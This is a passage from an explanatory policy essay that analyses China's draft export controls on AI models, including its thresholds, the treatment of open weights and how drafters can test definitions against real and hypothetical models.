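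Joining tests with "or" helps more when they flag different dangerous models. If the purpose test had flagged the same three dangerous models as the compute test, joining them would have caught no other dangerous models and would still have added harmless ones to the list. A second measure of size therefore adds less to a compute threshold than a test of purpose or data does.

The staged rule does better than "and" on both counts, but it costs more. If each evaluation uses the $1 million of computing that OpenAI assumed for its attacker, 32 evaluations cost $32 million, compared with $1 billion for testing all 1,000 models. In defending the Chinese draft, 玉渊谭天 makes the related point that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but checking its risks doesn't require retraining it, so governments and research groups that could never build such a model can still examine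 one.

A staged rule is a form of "and", because a model needs a licence only if the first stage selects it and it then fails the evaluation. The evaluators never see the fifth dangerous model, which neither first-stage test flagged. The first stage should therefore select models broadly by joining its tests with "or", since a false alarm there only delays a harmless model's release.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily developers can evade the rule. A developer has to avoid every test to escape an "or" rule but only one to escape an "and" rule, so it will pick whichever is easiest to avoid. A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and built for military use is therefore no harder to evade than its purpose test, however carefully officials measure the compute. Officials also need more evidence to enforce an "and" rule. Under "or", a parameter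 count taken from the published file can be enough to show that a model is covered, whereas under "and" they must prove its purpose as well.

### How the Chinese draft fits together

China's draft uses both kinds of combination. According to 商务部, its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the country's regulations on importing and exporting technology. Article 20 of the law lets the commerce ministry and other departments draw up and change a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. 央视新闻 reports that the ministries have revised this catalogue several times since 2001. The October draft would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. Of these 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

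*Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) goes through the AI entries in the draft's annex. Each entry's code ends in J if the technology is prohibited and in X if it is restricted. Entry 266501J would prohibit exports of large models trained on core data. Entry 266504X covers the largest and most capable models, and 266505X covers advanced agents. Other restricted entries cover hardware, including the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

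Early reports did not make clear how the draft combines its three indicators for large models. 荣智慧 writes that meeting any one of them is enough, so a model needs a licence if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten. The entry on important data applies separately.

The draft prohibits exporting an agent only if it has both high performance and a sensitive purpose. High performance alone makes the agent restricted. This division is sensible because a mistaken ban ends the export altogether, while a mistaken licence requirement means the developer has to fill in a form and wait. A ban should therefore require more evidence. The entry on core data departs from this pattern, because it would ban even a small, mediocre model for its training data alone.

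The public could comment until 15 November 2026. On 28 October, Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages, and on 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, and the interim registration rules stay in force until it takes effect.

### Does a new open model need permission?

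On the day the ministries published the draft, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* whether it meant the end of large Chinese open models. So far it has not, as Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration rules applied. But two provisions in the draft treat open releases slightly differently. One excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through an open release or an academic paper, while the other gives an automatic licence to companies that open-source AI technology.

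荣智慧 applies the exclusion to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning that DeepSeek put the model fully in the public domain by publishing the complete weights under a permissive licence. This could be read as exempting any fully open model, including one not yet released. Token Runner reads the draft more strictly and argues that new open releases are not exempt and qualify only for automatic licensing, so developers would have to apply before uploading the weights.

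The disagreement is about when openly released weights leave the controls. On the looser reading, publication itself takes them outside the controls, much as American guidance lets a scientist send a paper to a foreign journal. On the stricter reading, the weights are still private technology when the developer uploads them, so the upload is still controlled. The stricter reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers technology that has "already" become public. It also gives the automatic licence a purpose, since companies would have no reason to apply for one if every open release were exempt.

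The first registrations don't settle the question. The Chinese post by 玉渊谭天 says only that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration formalities and carried out the open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes 玉渊谭天 in English as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like permission. As Token Runner points out, registration is not a licence. 玉渊谭天 adds that companies now mostly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

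### What an automatic licence leaves to the state

According to the ministry's answers, published by 央视新闻, automatic licensing should "essentially" allow companies to export as soon as they have filed. The same treatment would apply when Chinese companies run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards. Developers of open models could then export them almost freely, but the state would still gain some control.

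The ministry would learn of a release before it happened. It could also delay or refuse a particular application, since the word "essentially" leaves room for exceptions, and it could end automatic approval for one class of models without rewriting the technical definition. A developer that published without applying would break the rule even if the ministry would have approved the release.

The government has considered tighter limits. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, cites the agency's July report that Chinese authorities had discussed possible limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The October draft is much milder, but it would create the procedure that a stricter policy would need.

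Automatic licensing would probably not help a model in the prohibited class. 刘红梅, a lawyer who took part in the consultations, told 玉渊谭天 that companies will be able to apply for permission to export restricted technologies but not prohibited ones. It is less clear whether the exclusion for public technology would help such a model, because the announcement does not require the publication to have been lawful. If somebody leaked a model trained on core data, others could argue that it had entered the public domain and that they were free to pass it on. A drafter should require lawful publication, or at least state that the exclusion does not protect whoever published the model.

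### Four Chinese models under the draft

荣智慧 applies the draft to four well-known models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. These are one magazine's judgments. Token Runner declines to say which companies' models the list would cover because the ministry names none.

The compute figures in the table are rough estimates. They assume that each model trained on 30 trillion tokens and uses 3% of its parameters for any one token, as Meituan's LongCat-2.0 does. They leave out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The parameter counts for Kimi K3 and Qwen come from the Chinese technology press, and the count for ERNIE 5.0 comes from Baidu.

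| Model | Training compute (estimate) | Total parameters | In the top ten? | Weights public? | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 trillion | Not needed for the result | Yes | Over the parameter line, but the published version is excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 trillion | Not needed for the result | Yes | Over the parameter line, but the published version is excluded |
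| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 × 10^24 | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Yes | Meets the rank test, but the published version is excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 trillion | Not needed for the result | No | Baidu needs a licence to transfer it abroad |

If these estimates are roughly right, none of the four models comes near 10^26 operations. Even the largest estimate, for Qwen3.8-Max, would have to be more than five times too low for the model to reach that threshold. The compute threshold, which the draft shares with the withdrawn American rule, would therefore cover none of them. The parameter threshold covers three of the models. Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is covered depends entirely on its rank, and 荣智慧 does not say which ranking puts it in the top ten.

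If all four developers still had their weights on private servers, each would need a licence to send its model abroad, because the draft joins its indicators by "or". If the draft used "and" with the same three thresholds, none of them would need a licence, since all four models fall short on compute.

Only ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence in its present form, and only for some kinds of export. Baidu could offer it to foreigners through an API without one, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign bank's servers, even though the bank would be a single customer under contract. If Baidu instead published the weights for everyone, the release would qualify for an automatic licence. The American exclusion for published material has the same odd effect of favouring public releases over private sales. This makes sense for a government that wants its models to spread, but not for one that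 wants to keep dangerous skills away from criminals.

The exclusion covers what is already public, so it would not automatically cover a successor. If Moonshot trained a new 2.8-trillion-parameter model, the weights would be new technology even if the company reused the published design. A successor to DeepSeek-V4-Pro of the same size would be harder to classify in advance, because it would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten on the day of export or used important data.

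### Four more models under single tests

Other models show how much the result depends on which test is used. Mistral Large 4 is a general model with about a trillion parameters, and The Next Web reported that Mistral released its weights in October 2026. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, another general model, on 1 December. Evo 2 is the open DNA model whose developers kept viruses that infect humans out of its training data.

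The fourth case is hypothetical. A company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of air-defence records, and publishes the result as an agent that assigns interceptors to incoming drones. The model has 50 billion active parameters, so the fine-tuning takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) = 1.5 × 10^19 operations, which is less than two millionths of the original training compute.

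Three illustrative rules each use a single test. The compute rule restricts models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The purpose rule restricts systems made specially or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The data rule restricts models trained mostly on biological sequences and those trained on more than 10 million tokens of listed military records.

| Model | Compute rule | Purpose rule | Data rule |
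|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Probably no licence | No licence | Probably no licence |
| Ergo | Probably no licence | No licence | Probably no licence |
| Evo 2 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Invented defence agent | No licence | Licence | Licence |

Whether Mistral Large 4 needs a licence under the compute test depends on its design. A dense model with a trillion parameters would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens and would need a licence. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, with 50 billion active parameters, would take 9 × 10^24 operations on the same number of tokens. Most recent models this large use mixture-of-experts designs, so the table assumes the lower figure.

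The evidence on Ergo's training compute is indirect. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations, and a model that large would be hard to run so cheaply. The verdicts on both general models under the training data test are also guesses, since nobody outside the companies can search either full corpus.

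Evo 2 needs a licence only under the data rule, because its training data is almost entirely DNA. That is a poor reason to restrict it, since its developers left out the viruses that most concern biosecurity experts. A rule based on hazard levels, such as the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would exempt the released model but could still cover a version fine-tuned on restricted measurements of human viruses.

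The defence agent falls far below the compute threshold, and lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover the agent along with Evo 2, Mistral Large 4 and very likely Ergo, because a model trained on 30 trillion tokens exceeds it with only 5.6 billion active parameters. The rule would cover them all because of their size, without distinguishing the one that directs weapons.

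Restricting any model that meets at least one of the three tests covers both Evo 2 and the defence agent. Requiring all three tests covers neither, and requiring both the purpose and data tests covers only the agent. The agent's developer could escape this last restriction by changing either the training data or the description of the agent, even though the result seems ideal.

None of the three rules is likely to restrict Mistral Large 4 or Ergo, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the two models can do. A staged rule aimed at hacking, with a filter at 10^24 operations, would send both models and the defence agent to an evaluation. The defence agent would probably pass, because assigning interceptors requires no skill at breaking into computers. A government that wanted to restrict both models that can hack and models built for military use would also need an entry for military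 purpose that applied regardless of the hacking test result.

### Models the definition should catch

Before adopting a definition, a drafter should test it on a list of models that it ought to catch, chosen to fit the aim of the restriction. If the aim is to limit hacking, the list might include GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to Anthropic's Mythos models in official or company tests. If the aim is to keep a rival from getting ahead, the list should contain the strongest models of the day, whatever they are good at. The drafter should apply the definition using only facts that the developer had before release. Tests run after GLM-5.3's weights were public, for example, would have come too late to restrict its release.

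Few real cases are available to test a definition, particularly in biology, where nobody has yet seen an open model cause a catastrophe. A drafter can add hypothetical ones, such as a model of Evo 2's size trained on the most hazardous class of virus data. Even a perfect result on a short list proves little, because a definition that catches only 55% of dangerous models would still catch all five on a list of five about 5% of the time (0.55^5).

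The drafter should also keep a few models off the list until the wording is finished. Otherwise the drafter can easily adjust the numbers until every known case comes out right, and the resulting thresholds, such as 2 trillion parameters or 20-step task chains, may fit only those cases. Testing the finished definition on the models kept back gives a fairer indication of how it will treat models that don't exist yet.

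### Models the definition should spare

The list of models to leave unrestricted should include hard cases, because almost any definition will look precise when tested only on easy ones. Good candidates are a model like the original GPT-4, which exceeds the EU's threshold but adds nothing to what people can already download, and the engine behind a strategy game, which meets some of China's criteria for military agents. Evo 2 also belongs if the drafter accepts that removing dangerous viruses from its training data was a sufficient safeguard.

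To estimate how many ordinary models the definition would cover, the drafter needs a random sample of uploads, because a handful of hard cases is little help. If the definition flags none of 300 randomly chosen models, the true rate is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no flags would be only about 5%. But that could still mean up to 2,000 of the 200,000 text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. If the definition flags none of 3,000 models, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 200 models, which an agency could plausibly examine.

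A computer can check the size of most models in such a sample. Somebody has to read the documentation to judge purpose and training data, and several people should classify the same models separately. If an engineer, a lawyer and an export official disagree about whether an assistant for a power company is "mainly" for critical infrastructure, developers will disagree too. The drafter can then fix the wording before a company has to risk a penalty by relying on its own interpretation.

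### Cheap changes that reverse the verdict

For every model that the definition catches, the drafter should look for the easiest change that would exempt it and estimate how much capability the developer would lose. A model just over the Chinese draft's parameter threshold could escape it by shrinking slightly, but larger models would have to shrink more. To get below 2 trillion parameters, a new model the size of Kimi K3 would need 29% fewer parameters, one the size of Qwen3.8-Max 43% fewer, and one the size of ERNIE 5.0 17% fewer.

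DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten with 1.6 trillion parameters, which suggests that even the larger cuts in parameter count need not ruin a model's performance. Joining the parameter and rank tests with "or" helps because a model that a developer shrinks below the parameter threshold still meets the rank test if it remains among the world's best.

The invented defence agent is easier to free from a badly written rule.

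| Change by the developer | Rule it escapes | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the agent as software for dispatching ambulances | A purpose rule based on the developer's description | Almost nothing |
| Trains it on simulated attacks instead of military records | The data rule | Possibly some accuracy |
| Mixes in 50 billion tokens of web text | A data rule with a 0.1% limit | Computing time |
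| Publishes the weights without the surrounding software | A rule that covers only complete agents | Little, because users can rebuild the software |

In the third case, the military records make up just under 0.1% of the enlarged corpus. Training on the extra text would take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, a thousand times as much as the original fine-tuning but still less than 0.2% of the base model's training compute. A fixed limit of 10 million tokens would close this gap. Officials could check the ambulance description against what the developer rewarded in training, since an agent that learned to shoot down drones is unlikely to be meant for ambulances.

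The drafter should also check for small changes that would bring a harmless model under the rule. Under a top-ten test, a model's rank can rise because a competitor withdraws a better one. Under a parameter threshold, a developer might cross the line by adding experts that make the model cheaper to run but no more capable. Under a data test, a routine update of the web corpus could bring in a listed document that the developer did not mean to collect. If such accidents can bring a model under the rule, the developer needs a way to correct the classification before the release date.
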